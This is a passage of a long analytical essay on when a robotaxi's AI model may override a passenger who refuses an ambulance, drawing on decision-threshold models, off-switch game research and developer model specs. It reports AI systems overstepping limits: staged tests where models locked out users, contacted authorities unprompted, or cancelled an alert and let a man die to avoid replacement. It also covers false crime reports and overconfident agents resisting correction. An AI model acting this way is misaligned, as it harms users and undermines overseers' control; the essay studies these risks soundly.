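which is the same as requiring p to be greater than (C + A) ÷ (B + C).

If nobody has objected, A is zero and the threshold simplifies to 1 ÷ (1 + B/C). Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, credit this version to two doctors, Pauker and Kassirer. If acting would do 99 times as much good in a real emergency as harm in a false one, a 1% chance that the emergency is real is enough to justify acting.

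For Austin's unresponsive riders, p is about 3%, by the local ambulance commander's estimate, and A is zero because they haven't refused anything. Calling 911 is then justified only if B is more than about 32 times C. This condition is probably easy to meet. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million. If a false alarm costs everyone involved $1,500 in total, the calls are worth making as long as they prevent one death in every 9,000 or so. The case for calling is weaker when someone else is waiting for the same ambulance, because C is then much higher.

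B is easy to overstate because it covers only the harm that help would prevent. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives an example in which the harm is 95 from an undetected disease, 15 from a treated one, and 5 from an unneeded intervention. The benefit of treating is therefore 80 rather than 95, and the threshold is 5 ÷ (5 + 80), or about 6%.

p and B are also easy to mismatch. If p is the chance of a heart attack, B has to be the average benefit across all heart attacks, including those that people would survive without an ambulance. Using the value of a saved life as B requires a far lower p, the chance that the man will die unless someone acts. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn doctors about a related mistake, counting the same bad outcome in both the probability and the benefit.

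### When the passenger refuses

If the man resembles the people who go to emergency departments with chest pain, his p is about 5% before he says anything about an ambulance. If he doesn't object, B therefore has to be more than 19 times C.

His refusal raises A, because he has now expressed a wish. It may also lower p, because he knows things about his own body that the remote assistant doesn't. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of people with harmless chest pain would refuse an ambulance, but only 30% of people having a heart attack would. Of 100 passengers like him, 95 would have harmless pain and five would be having a heart attack. On average, 57 of the first group and 1.5 of the second would refuse. The chance of a heart attack among those who refuse is therefore 1.5 in 58.5, or about 2.6%, roughly half the original 5%.

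How far p should fall depends on why he refuses. If he has had the same pain five times and it was always reflux, p should fall. If he is worried about the bill, p should stay at 5%, because that worry isn't evidence about his heart. Some refusals should raise p, such as "I'm fine" from a passenger who has started to slur his words.

The table shows how much benefit the call would need to bring if overriding a refusal were exactly as bad as a false alarm.

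| What the assistant knows | p | A | B must be more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rider doesn't respond | 3% | 0 | 32 × C |
| He has chest pain and hasn't objected | 5% | 0 | 19 × C |
| He refuses because of the bill | 5% | C | 39 × C |
| He refuses because he recognises his heartburn | 2.6% | C | 77 × C |

A also depends on his reason. It is small if he is only mistaken about a fact, and much larger if he understands the risk and accepts it. If A were five times C for the man with heartburn, B would have to be more than 230 times C.

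The assistant should also weigh the other harms by how much they matter to the passenger. In Djulbegovic and colleagues' version of the formula, a patient who minds the harms of treatment twice as much as the illness it prevents has double the threshold of someone who minds them equally. An ambulance bill that would annoy one passenger could leave another unable to pay his rent. The assistant should count that effect in C, but not again in A.

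### What a question is worth

Asking a question before acting can be very valuable. Suppose that 100 passengers refuse an ambulance because of the bill, and that B is exactly 39 times C. In units of C, calling an ambulance for all of them brings a benefit of 195 (39 for each of five heart attacks) and a harm of 195 (one for each of 95 false alarms and 100 overrides). Calling for everyone is therefore no better than doing nothing.

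Suppose she first asks each of the 100 men whether the pain is spreading to his arm or jaw. Four of the five having heart attacks say yes, and so do 19 of the other 95. If she calls an ambulance only for those 23, the benefit is 156 and the cost is 42, a net gain of 114. One man having a heart attack goes home without an ambulance, though she can still warn him.

Asking the passenger a question helps only if the answer could change what the agent does. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer worked out two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing, and between the two, the test result should decide. A passenger who yawns is below the lower threshold, and one who has stopped breathing is well above the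 upper one. Questions are most useful for a passenger with chest pain, who falls between the two.

A conversation can also remove A altogether. If he hears the risk explained and agrees to an ambulance, there is nothing left to override.

### What waiting costs

B shrinks while the agent asks questions. In *Influence of advanced life support response time on out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, a study of 4,278 cardiac arrests in Taipei, each minute's delay in advanced care reduced the chance of surviving to leave hospital by 7% and the chance of a good neurological outcome by 9%. At 7% a minute, about half of B is lost after ten minutes.

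*Timing is survival*, a modelling study of four Norwegian municipalities, estimates the gain from calling sooner. In Bergen, where an ambulance takes about ten minutes, a call one minute earlier raised simulated survival from 47.7% to 51.2%. The model also predicts 98.5% survival if the call comes ten minutes earlier, which is implausibly high, so it is best used for small changes in call time.

In the example, a minute of questions would reduce the gain from 114 to about 103, ten minutes would reduce it to about 33, and 18 minutes would eliminate it. These figures are too pessimistic for the man in the cab, because the 7% comes from people whose hearts had already stopped. While he is talking, the assistant can take a few minutes to ask questions.

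She has much less time with a silent rider who may not be breathing. According to the review *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, irreversible brain injury speeds up after about four minutes without CPR, and late recognition and late emergency calls are among the avoidable delays. So she should call before she has finished checking on him. Calling first doesn't solve the problem with the man who refuses, because he objects to the call itself.

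### How much certainty each step needs

The rule also explains why a graded response should start with mild steps. The figures below are invented and scaled so that the harm from a false ambulance call equals 1. Each row assumes that the steps above it haven't resolved the situation.

| Step | Benefit if the emergency is real | Cost if it is false | Cost of overriding him | p must be more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
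| Ask | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.2% |
| Warn | 10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1% |
| Tell a chosen contact | 15 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 3% |
| Call emergency services | 39 | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| Stop or reroute, with an ambulance already on its way to his home | 5 | 2 | 10 | Never justified |

Asking saves nobody by itself, but it has a benefit of 10 here because about one man in four might accept help once someone asks. Asking requires so little certainty because it has almost no downside. The individual numbers are disputable, but with the downsides assumed here, calling an ambulance would have to do about 100 times as much good as asking before the two required the same certainty.

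In the last row, even certainty wouldn't justify stopping the car, although a more serious emergency might be expected to justify a more forceful step. Once an ambulance is on its way to his house, the only benefit of stopping is whatever time it saves. In this example that benefit is 5, and the harm of overruling him about where he is going is 10. If he lived 40 minutes away and the cab were passing a hospital, the benefit might be 30 and the threshold about 38%. An operator should therefore compare each step with the next milder one, not with doing nothing.

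### The off-switch game

The threshold rule treats the man's refusal partly as evidence, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often he is wrong. AI researchers have studied the very similar problem of whether a robot should let a human switch it off.

In Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues' *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to decide whether to allow it. In the cab, the action would be calling an ambulance, and the passenger saying "don't call anyone" would be the off switch.

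If the human always decides correctly, the robot never loses by waiting for her decision, even if it is already very confident. She allows the action when it is good for her and stops it when it is bad. But people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

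Suppose, for example, that an action is worth +10 to the passenger with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1, and that the passenger decides wrongly with probability e.

- **Acting without asking** is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8.
- **Deferring to the passenger** is worth 0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 10 = 9 − 10e.

The agent would be wrong 10% of the time if it acted on its own judgment, so it should defer only if the passenger's error rate, e, is below 0.1. If he is wrong 5% of the time, deferring is worth 8.5. If he is very drunk and wrong 30% of the time, deferring is worth 6, and the agent should act.

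This gives a reason for testing capacity that does not depend on respect. The paramedic's questions are a rough way to estimate e. But "wrong" has to mean wrong by the passenger's own standards. If he would rather run a small risk than spend the night in hospital, calling the ambulance is bad for him and his refusal is correct, even if the assistant judges it foolish.

The balance between acting and deferring shifts when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) gives an example in which an assistant called Rob could book a hotel for Alice. Rob's estimate of the hotel's worth to her ranges from −10 to 90, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and deferring to a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. Because deferring gains only 0.5, a chance of about 1.2% that her answer is misleading is enough to make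 it better not to defer. The case for deferring to the passenger with chest pain is much stronger, because by the assistant's estimate he probably doesn't need an ambulance.

### An agent that overrates its own judgement

The calculation uses the agent's estimate of its own reliability, which may be wrong. Suppose an agent estimates that it is right 99% of the time but is really right 90% of the time, and the passenger is wrong 5% of the time. The agent calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.4, so it overrides the passenger. In fact, acting is worth 8 and deferring 8.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. An underconfident cab might, for example, ask a healthy rider every two minutes whether he was all right.

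*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that tries to work out what its owner wants from a series of orders. If the owner sometimes gives bad orders, a robot with an accurate model of her can do better by sometimes disobeying than by always obeying. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot eventually gains from being able to disobey, but the more slowly it learns what she wants.

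Milli and colleagues then gave the robot an inaccurate model. If the model left out some of the things the owner cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that simply followed orders, a danger they call "rebellion regret". If the model included irrelevant things, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that simply followed orders. They recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now.

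A cab company could easily build an agent with the first kind of model. Software that accounts for heart attacks but not for ambulance bills, nurses at home or a fear of hospitals would treat the man's refusal as a mistake, because nothing in its model could explain it. Milli and colleagues' robot could follow its first ten orders, check whether its model explained them, and keep obeying if the model didn't. An agent with only one 20-minute ride to learn from can't do that, but it can ask the passenger for his reason and treat an unexpected one as a sign that its model is incomplete.

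Sometimes the agent knows more than the passenger. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that acting without asking can be best even when the human is perfectly rational, if each side knows something the other doesn't. In one example, a human wants to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the AI knows which version the deletion code is for. If the AI always waits for her approval, the average payoff is 1. If it runs the less dangerous code immediately and asks only about the more dangerous code, the average payoff is 1.75.

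The assistant and the man are in a similar position. She may see on camera that he has gone grey and is sweating, and he knows about his reflux. But they can talk, and Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can make the decision with no loss. Telling him "you look grey and you're sweating" is therefore better than silently acting on what she sees, provided he is well enough to use the information.

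The off-switch game has no equivalent of A, so the robot defers only because the human's answer is useful evidence. Neth points out that such a robot could listen to the answer and still ignore it if it was already confident enough. An agent that treats a passenger's refusal only as evidence can therefore override him when it is sure he is wrong.

### Can one sum hold all of this?

Putting a number on A is the hardest part of the rule. Suppose calling an ambulance would prevent one death in every 50 heart attacks among men who refuse one because they think they recognise their usual heartburn. With p at 2.6% and the earlier dollar figures, the call is worth about $5,200 on average, before counting the harm of overriding him. So the assistant should respect his refusal only if ignoring it is worse than losing $5,200. Many people would say this comparison makes no sense, because a man's say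 over his own body and his chance of survival can't be measured in the same unit.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) extends the game to people with several competing values. Without a common scale, one option is clearly better only if it does better on every value. Calling an ambulance is better for the man's heart but worse for his privacy, so neither option is clearly better and the robot is undecided. Benavoli and colleagues expect that a robot would defer more often in this setting, because several values are harder to learn than one. That seems right for the cab too, because the assistant has to do something, and if nobody else can rank the options for the man, his own ranking is the obvious one to use.

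Some philosophers object that A shouldn't be in the sum. Kim and colleagues treat respect for autonomy as a filter, so that an agent may compare benefits only among actions that pass it. On this view, no value of B can justify an override that fails the filter. The filter does allow some force. If a woman is crossing the road to catch a bus and hasn't noticed a car, a stranger may pull her back, because her plan was to cross only if no cars were coming. It also allows interference that someone has given informed consent to, which favours asking riders in advance.

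The man's plan may contain a similar condition, such as "go home, as long as this is only heartburn". But the stranger could see the car, whereas the assistant thinks there is only a 5% chance of a heart attack. She can tell him about the risk, and if he still wants to go home, his plan no longer depends on a mistake. Under a strict filter, she must then let him go even if she is 95% sure he is having a heart attack, which many people would find hard to accept.

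Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, make a similar distinction for machines that refuse orders. They argue that the user should be able to overrule a refusal meant for the user's own safety, but not one that protects other people, who haven't agreed to the risk. They also want the machine to give its reasons, and a user who overrules it to accept liability. In a cab, the man could accept liability by saying on the recorded line that he understands the danger and still wants to go home.

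### One policy, thousands of cabs

A taxi driver who ignores a passenger's refusal affects one passenger, but if a cab company makes this its policy, it applies in every car, and riders will find out. Kim and colleagues use ambulance sirens to explain why this matters. Any single ambulance would arrive sooner with its siren on, but if every ambulance used its siren on every trip, other drivers would learn to ignore sirens.

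Riders may stop mentioning their symptoms to the cab, much as fear of a report keeps some people from seeking help elsewhere. The rule can count this as another harm. In the example where B is 39 times C, an ambulance for a willing passenger with chest pain is worth 39 × 5% − 1 × 95%, or about one unit. If each override led two such passengers to keep quiet on later rides, it would do two more units of harm, and the threshold for overriding a refusal would double from 5% to 10%. C would also rise if the fleet made enough false calls to keep ambulances from other people.

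A single setting also has to serve very different riders. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer who programs one robot for a customer she hasn't met, knowing only how preferences vary among customers in general. The robot does best when it is as uncertain as she is about what the customer wants, and making it more cautious than that reduces its value. A cab company can partly avoid this problem because its customers have accounts, so it could ask each of them, before any emergency, how much they would mind if the cab called an ambulance they had refused.

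## What are AI models told to do in an emergency, and what do they do in tests?

A cab company that wants its cars to talk to riders will probably build the assistant on an existing AI model, which comes with its developer's rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and OpenAI's Model Spec does the same for the models behind ChatGPT. Both companies train their models to follow these documents. The documents show what two leading developers want a model to do when a man tells it that his chest hurts, though neither covers Gemini, the Google assistant in some Waymos.

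### Telling him to call for help

Under Anthropic's constitution, a business that builds on Claude may restrict it to certain subjects, so a cab company could tell it to discuss only the ride. But if someone's life is at risk, Claude should refer the user to emergency services or give basic safety information, whatever the business has told it. The business also may not use Claude to keep users from help they urgently need. Waymo's prototype assistant would just about meet this standard, since its instructions told it to send riders to Support or 911.

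OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar rule in its section on preventing imminent real-world harm. Under the 2025 editions, a model that comes across someone in immediate danger should express concern and offer safety advice, including a referral to emergency services where appropriate. It should rely on directly apparent evidence and not interrogate the user or try to deceive or manipulate anyone. It can speak up on weaker evidence if a child or another vulnerable person may be involved.

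The ban on deception would stop a model from pretending the car has broken down, as Waymo reportedly did in San Mateo. The ban on interrogation is less helpful in a cab, because the assistant needs to ask whether the man's pain is spreading to his arm or jaw. A model that has learned not to pry might not ask, even though one question is hardly an interrogation.

OpenAI (2025) promises people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, but only encourages businesses that build on its models to do the same. A rider may therefore have a weaker assurance of getting this information from a cab's assistant than from ChatGPT on their phone.

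Still, both developers clearly want a model to tell him to call an ambulance. This may not help him much, since he already knows he could call one and has decided not to.

### Calling after he has said no

OpenAI's rules come closer to covering a passenger who refuses help. The Model Spec ranks instructions by who gave them. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then its instructions for a particular product, then instructions from the business that built the service, then the user's. The cab company's instructions therefore outrank the passenger's. If the company has told the model to call 911 for chest pain whether or not the passenger agrees, and none of OpenAI's own rules forbids it, the model should call.

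If the company has given no such instruction, the 2025 Spec weighs against overriding the passenger. A model that can act in the world must keep to a scope that it and the user both understand, which covers what it may do, what it may spend and when it must stop and ask. It may not exceed that scope without approval, even when doing so looks better for the user. OpenAI added this rule in September 2025, after releasing an agent that could take actions for users, and compared the agent to a consultant working under an agreed contract, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

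In the Spec's example, a user is having trouble with a peer. The model can suggest how to approach the peer but must never message them on its own. By the same reasoning, it can urge the man with chest pain to call an ambulance but can't call one for him.

This rule works badly if he then collapses. An emergency call may not be in the agreed scope, and he can no longer approve one, so the model would do nothing if it followed the rule literally. OpenAI surely doesn't want that, and the Spec also tells models to consider people's plausible unstated goals, which usually include staying alive. But a cab company shouldn't leave this to the model's interpretation. It can include emergency calls in the scope when it designs the service, and it should tell riders, because the user has to understand the scope too.

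The Spec also has rules on side effects, such as spending the user's money or sending an email. A model should prefer actions that are the least disruptive and easy to reverse. These preferences can conflict in a cab, where phoning the man's daughter is less disruptive than sending an ambulance but harder to undo.

OpenAI sets such tight limits partly for political reasons. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. If OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey according to what is good for society, it would be judging morality for everyone who used them. That is a good reason for a model not to refuse lawful requests it disapproves of, but a weaker reason for not calling an ambulance, since hardly anyone disputes that a heart attack is harmful.

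### The October 2026 rewrite

OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The new edition has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), harm minimisation includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

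Those two values conflict in the cab. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI, points out in his commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the five values often conflict. He complains that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

The passages he quotes give some guidance on paternalism. A model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgment for theirs. A model may point out consequences the user has overlooked and help him think again, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what he might eventually decide as a decision he has already made. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user may regret sending.

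In the cab, this means the model can't justify the call by predicting that the man will be grateful tomorrow, even if the prediction is right. This is stricter than the off-switch game, in which a confident enough robot acts on its own estimate of what the human wants. The quoted passages don't address the fact that a man who dies of a heart attack can't reconsider later, as someone who sends an angry email usually can.

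Two smaller changes also matter for a cab. OpenAI has moved its rules on side effects down to the user level, so users and businesses can now explicitly override them. Mowshowitz regrets this, although he reports an AI model's assessment that it would make little practical difference. A cab company could use the change to instruct its assistant to accept the side effects of false alarms. Under the new edition, models also must not get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. If the man has validly ruled out an ambulance, the model can't ask his daughter to call one instead.

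### What Anthropic leaves to judgment

Anthropic relies less on a ranking of instructions. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good values and judgment to strict rules, because rules often fail to anticipate situations. They want Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions about his own life, and to care about his long-term wellbeing "without being paternalistic". When someone wants help with a lawful activity that endangers only himself, Claude's constitution tells it to weigh his welfare against his autonomy and generally favour autonomy.

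That passage is about helping someone take a risk, such as planning a solo climb. It suggests that Claude should let the man go home, but it doesn't directly address whether Claude may call an ambulance while he does. Under the constitution, Claude should also take special responsibility for harm it causes, while its role puts many limits on stepping in to prevent harm that nobody has asked it to deal with. If Claude has to depart from what people expect of it, it should choose a cautious option, such as raising a concern or declining to continue.

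Anthropic's guidance is most explicit about reporting wrongdoing to outsiders. For now, it wants Claude to basically rule out doing this without authorisation, because Claude's judgment isn't yet good enough, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for dealing with such reports. It accepts that unauthorised reporting could in principle be right if the misconduct were severe and Claude had tried everything else. OpenAI's 2025 Spec likewise bars models from acting as enforcers of law or morality, though OpenAI itself may refer a case to the police after a human has reviewed it.

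| Situation | Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) | OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone's life is at risk | Refer the user to emergency services, whatever the business says | Express concern and offer safety advice, including emergency services |
| An adult makes a risky choice about his own life | Weigh his welfare, but generally favour his autonomy | Push back politely, then respect his decision |
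| The model finds evidence of wrongdoing | Raise concerns or decline to continue, but don't report it to outsiders without permission | Don't act as an enforcer of law or morality |
| A user who needs an ambulance refuses one | No specific rule | No specific rule, but stay within the agreed scope |

The reasons for not reporting wrongdoing apply only partly to calling an ambulance. A model can misread symptoms as easily as it can misread accounts, but a mistaken ambulance call accuses nobody, and the man can send the crew away. Calling the police about a rider with a gun is much more like whistleblowing. Developers could reasonably allow a model to call an ambulance but forbid it to report a rider to the police, but neither document makes that distinction.

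### What models did when they found wrongdoing

Researchers have mostly tested this kind of independent action with staged crimes rather than medical emergencies. The best-known results are in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a safety report Anthropic published with the model in May 2025. Testers gave the model a command line, evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, and instructions such as "take initiative" or "act boldly". Anthropic wrote that the model would then "frequently take very bold action", including locking users out of systems and sending mass emails to journalists and law enforcement. In one example, the staged wrongdoing was a drug company falsifying trial data.

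Earlier Claude models had done the same thing less readily. Anthropic thought such reports might be appropriate in principle but warned that they could go wrong if a user gave the model incomplete or misleading information. It advised users to be careful with instructions that invite this much initiative. A cab company could easily write such an instruction by accident. For example, "Rider safety comes first, so use your initiative" resembles the wording that made Claude Opus 4 more likely to act on its own.

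*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, published by Agrawal and colleagues in late 2025, tested this more systematically. The researchers gave models from several developers a routine task, tools, and documents containing evidence of misconduct. They then counted how often each model disclosed the misconduct to an outside party, such as a regulator, without the user's instruction or knowledge.

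The rates varied widely between families of models, and they also depended on the set-up:

- **A moral nudge** in the standing instructions raised the rate substantially.
- **A more complicated task** lowered it.
- **More tools and a detailed workflow**, which gave the model obvious things to do other than contact outsiders, also lowered it.

A cab company that switches to another developer's model could therefore change how often its cars contact the police, even if its own instructions stay the same. More encouragingly, the effect of the workflow suggests that a model with an easy way to alert the company's staff would be less likely to contact outsiders on its own.

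A model might also behave differently if it recognises a test. Agrawal and colleagues checked for this and found fewer signs of it than in comparable earlier work. These results are for 2025 models, and developers have since released much newer ones. The results are stronger evidence that wording and tools can greatly change a model's behaviour than they are of how often today's models would report anyone.

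### A man trapped in a server room

One well-known test did involve a medical emergency. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic put models in charge of a fictional company's email. In the most extreme scenario, an executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen. The model didn't have to call for help, because an automatic alert was about to summon the emergency services. But it could cancel alerts, supposedly so that it could deal with false alarms.

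Most of the models tested were willing to cancel the alert and let the executive die when he threatened to replace them and his plans conflicted with their assigned goal. The researchers called the scenario extremely contrived, and a cab's assistant would have no comparable reason to let a passenger die. In the wider study, direct instructions not to cause harm reduced the bad behaviour but did not eliminate it.

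The cancel function is the part most relevant to a cab. An operator that gets too many false alarms might well let its assistant cancel emergency calls that seem unnecessary, and then tell it to keep the number of calls down. Even with no threat to its own future, the assistant would then have a reason to decide that the man with chest pain was fine. It would be safer to let the assistant start a call but leave cancelling to a human.

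Nobody appears to have published a test in which an agent can dial 911 and a sick adult tells it not to, which is the problem a cab faces. Pallikala and Hariprasad (2026), in *EEFA*, help explain why. They argue that the leading tests of AI agents measure whether the agent completes its task, while safety tests measure whether someone can get it to do something plainly harmful. Ethics tests mostly have a model judge a scenario rather than act in one.

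Their proposed scoring system covers five areas, with respect for autonomy and avoiding harm each counting for 25% of the total. They report no results from it. It could also give the same total to opposite responses to the man in the cab. Suppose one agent calls an ambulance and gets 4 out of 10 for autonomy and 8 for avoiding harm, while another drives him home and gets 8 and 4. If they do equally well in the other areas, their totals are identical.

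A more useful test would repeat the same conversation hundreds of times, changing one detail at a time, such as the passenger's symptoms, his reason for refusing, or the company's instructions. It would separately count how often the model called for help when a passenger turned out to have heartburn and could decide for himself, and how often it failed to call when a passenger had collapsed. An operator could run this test before putting a model in any car.

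Developers' general scores are a poor substitute for tests of emergencies. OpenAI's later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s, in percent, in its own tests of how well they follow the Model Spec. At 87%, a model would fail about one test in eight. The score is an average that covers everything from honesty to the quality of the model's work, so a model with that score could handle emergencies very well or very badly. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, which usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of what they currently do.

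### The case for disobedience

Slavkovik and colleagues argue that disobedience can be an essential safety feature in machines, because people sometimes give commands by mistake, with bad intentions or without understanding the situation. In one of their examples, a blind man tells his robot guide dog to go because the pedestrian light is green, but a driver is running the red light and would kill him if the robot obeyed.

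This is a strong example because the man wants to cross safely and doesn't know about the car. But Slavkovik and colleagues aren't entirely consistent. They first put the guide dog among the cases where the human should have no power to insist, then argue that users should be able to overrule a refusal that protects only themselves. The best way to reconcile these positions is probably to consider whether there is time to explain the danger. The dog should stop at once because it can't explain the danger before the car arrives, but someone who has heard the explanation and still wants to take a risk should usually be allowed to.

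The man with chest pain has time to hear an explanation, so on this view the final decision is his. The argument also concerns a machine that refuses to act, whereas he has ordered the cab not to call anyone. To disobey him, the cab would have to bring in strangers, spend money and disclose his symptoms, so it needs a better reason than a guide dog needs to disobey by standing still.

Slavkovik and colleagues also discuss a robot taxi whose passenger orders an illegal U-turn to get to hospital sooner. They would let him force the turn if nothing but the law were at stake and he accepted liability, so he could perhaps do it on an empty street but not in traffic. Few operators will like this idea, because a passenger's promise to accept liability wouldn't help much if he couldn't pay for a crash, and people in a hurry can easily lie about having a sick relative.

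They suggest three ways to build a machine that can refuse commands. It could follow a fixed list of forbidden commands, which is easy to explain but can't handle unforeseen situations. It could check whether a command is feasible, safe, acceptable and efficient, but only when something triggers the check. Or it could learn from experience which situations need checking. For a cab, a short fixed list seems the best start, since learning from experience would mean practising on passengers who may be having heart attacks.

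Another of their reasons for refusing could be dangerous in an emergency. A machine may leave a task undone if it believes somebody else is responsible and will do it. Their example is a cleaning robot that ignores a spill because another robot will clean that floor later. In a Waymo, the voice assistant might leave a sick rider to the remote staff, who might not know anything was wrong.

### The case against

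Models can misread a situation badly. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one AI model tests others in staged scenarios. In a trial with 14 models, some tried to report "wrongdoing" that the scenario made explicitly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic's researchers suggested that the models were responding to the story's pattern more than to any harm. A cab's assistant could similarly mistake a rider clutching his chest while telling a joke for someone having a medical emergency.

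During long tasks, AI agents can also report crimes that didn't happen. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had models run a simulated vending-machine business. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet mishandled its deliveries, declared the business closed, and then tried to report the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Nobody received the message because the FBI wasn't part of the simulation. The model is old, but an agent with a working phone line would have wasted an investigator's time.

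People can also deceive a model. Someone who wanted to frighten a former girlfriend could tell her cab's assistant through an open window that she had a gun. To protect models from manipulation, the 2025 Spec tells them to ignore instructions hidden in web pages and other untrusted material, and not to reinterpret their top rules because someone claims that thousands of people will die. But a passenger who shouts "she'll die if you don't call someone" may be telling the truth, and a model that has learned to distrust dramatic claims could dismiss him.

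Responsibility for a mistake is also harder to assign when a model makes the call. If a remote assistant makes a malicious or careless call, the company can discipline her and a court can question her. If a model calls against the passenger's wishes, the cab company can blame the developer's training, and the developer can blame the company's instructions. Slavkovik and colleagues propose that users accept liability when they overrule the machine, but that doesn't help here, because the passenger told the model not to call and never accepted liability for its doing so.

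A mistaken model is also likely to repeat its mistake in every car that runs it with the same instructions. Anthropic gives this as one reason for Claude to be more cautious than a human professional about acting alone. Running the same model in every car can also be an advantage, since a company that discovers the fault can correct it in all of them by the next morning.

### Letting the model flag and a human decide

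An operator can leave the decision to staff and still get much of the benefit. The model listens for signs of trouble, tells the passenger it is connecting him to a remote staff member, and sends that person a short summary. The staff member then talks to the passenger and decides whether to call anyone. Waymo's prototype already had a tool for calling support. OpenAI handles dangerous users in roughly this way, since its models aren't allowed to contact the police but its staff can.

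The summary needs to give the assistant the facts that matter, such as "Chest pain for ten minutes, says it is reflux, has refused an ambulance, speech normal." This would save her perhaps a minute compared with "Rider distressed", which would leave her to start from the beginning, and she would know about the rider's refusal before she spoke to him. The model should report his words separately from its own guess, so that she can disagree with the guess.

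The man may object to this too, because he said not to call anyone and the model has just called the company. This is a small override, comparable to opening the audio line, and much easier to justify than calling an ambulance. He is in the company's car, and its staff may already owe him help. But the model should tell him before it connects the call, since a rider who discovers that someone has been listening without his knowledge will probably say less the next time he feels ill.

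Human review adds a delay, which matters most for a passenger who has stopped breathing. It also depends on someone answering, so the company has to decide beforehand what the model may do if no one does. The reviewer sees only what the model flags, so staff should sometimes check rides that it passed as normal.

Reviewers may also approve everything without thinking, especially if they could lose their jobs for refusing but face no penalty for sending an unnecessary ambulance. The company can check its records to see how often staff reject the model's suggestions. If the model suggested an ambulance 500 times last month and staff agreed every time, the model is making the decision and the review only delays it.
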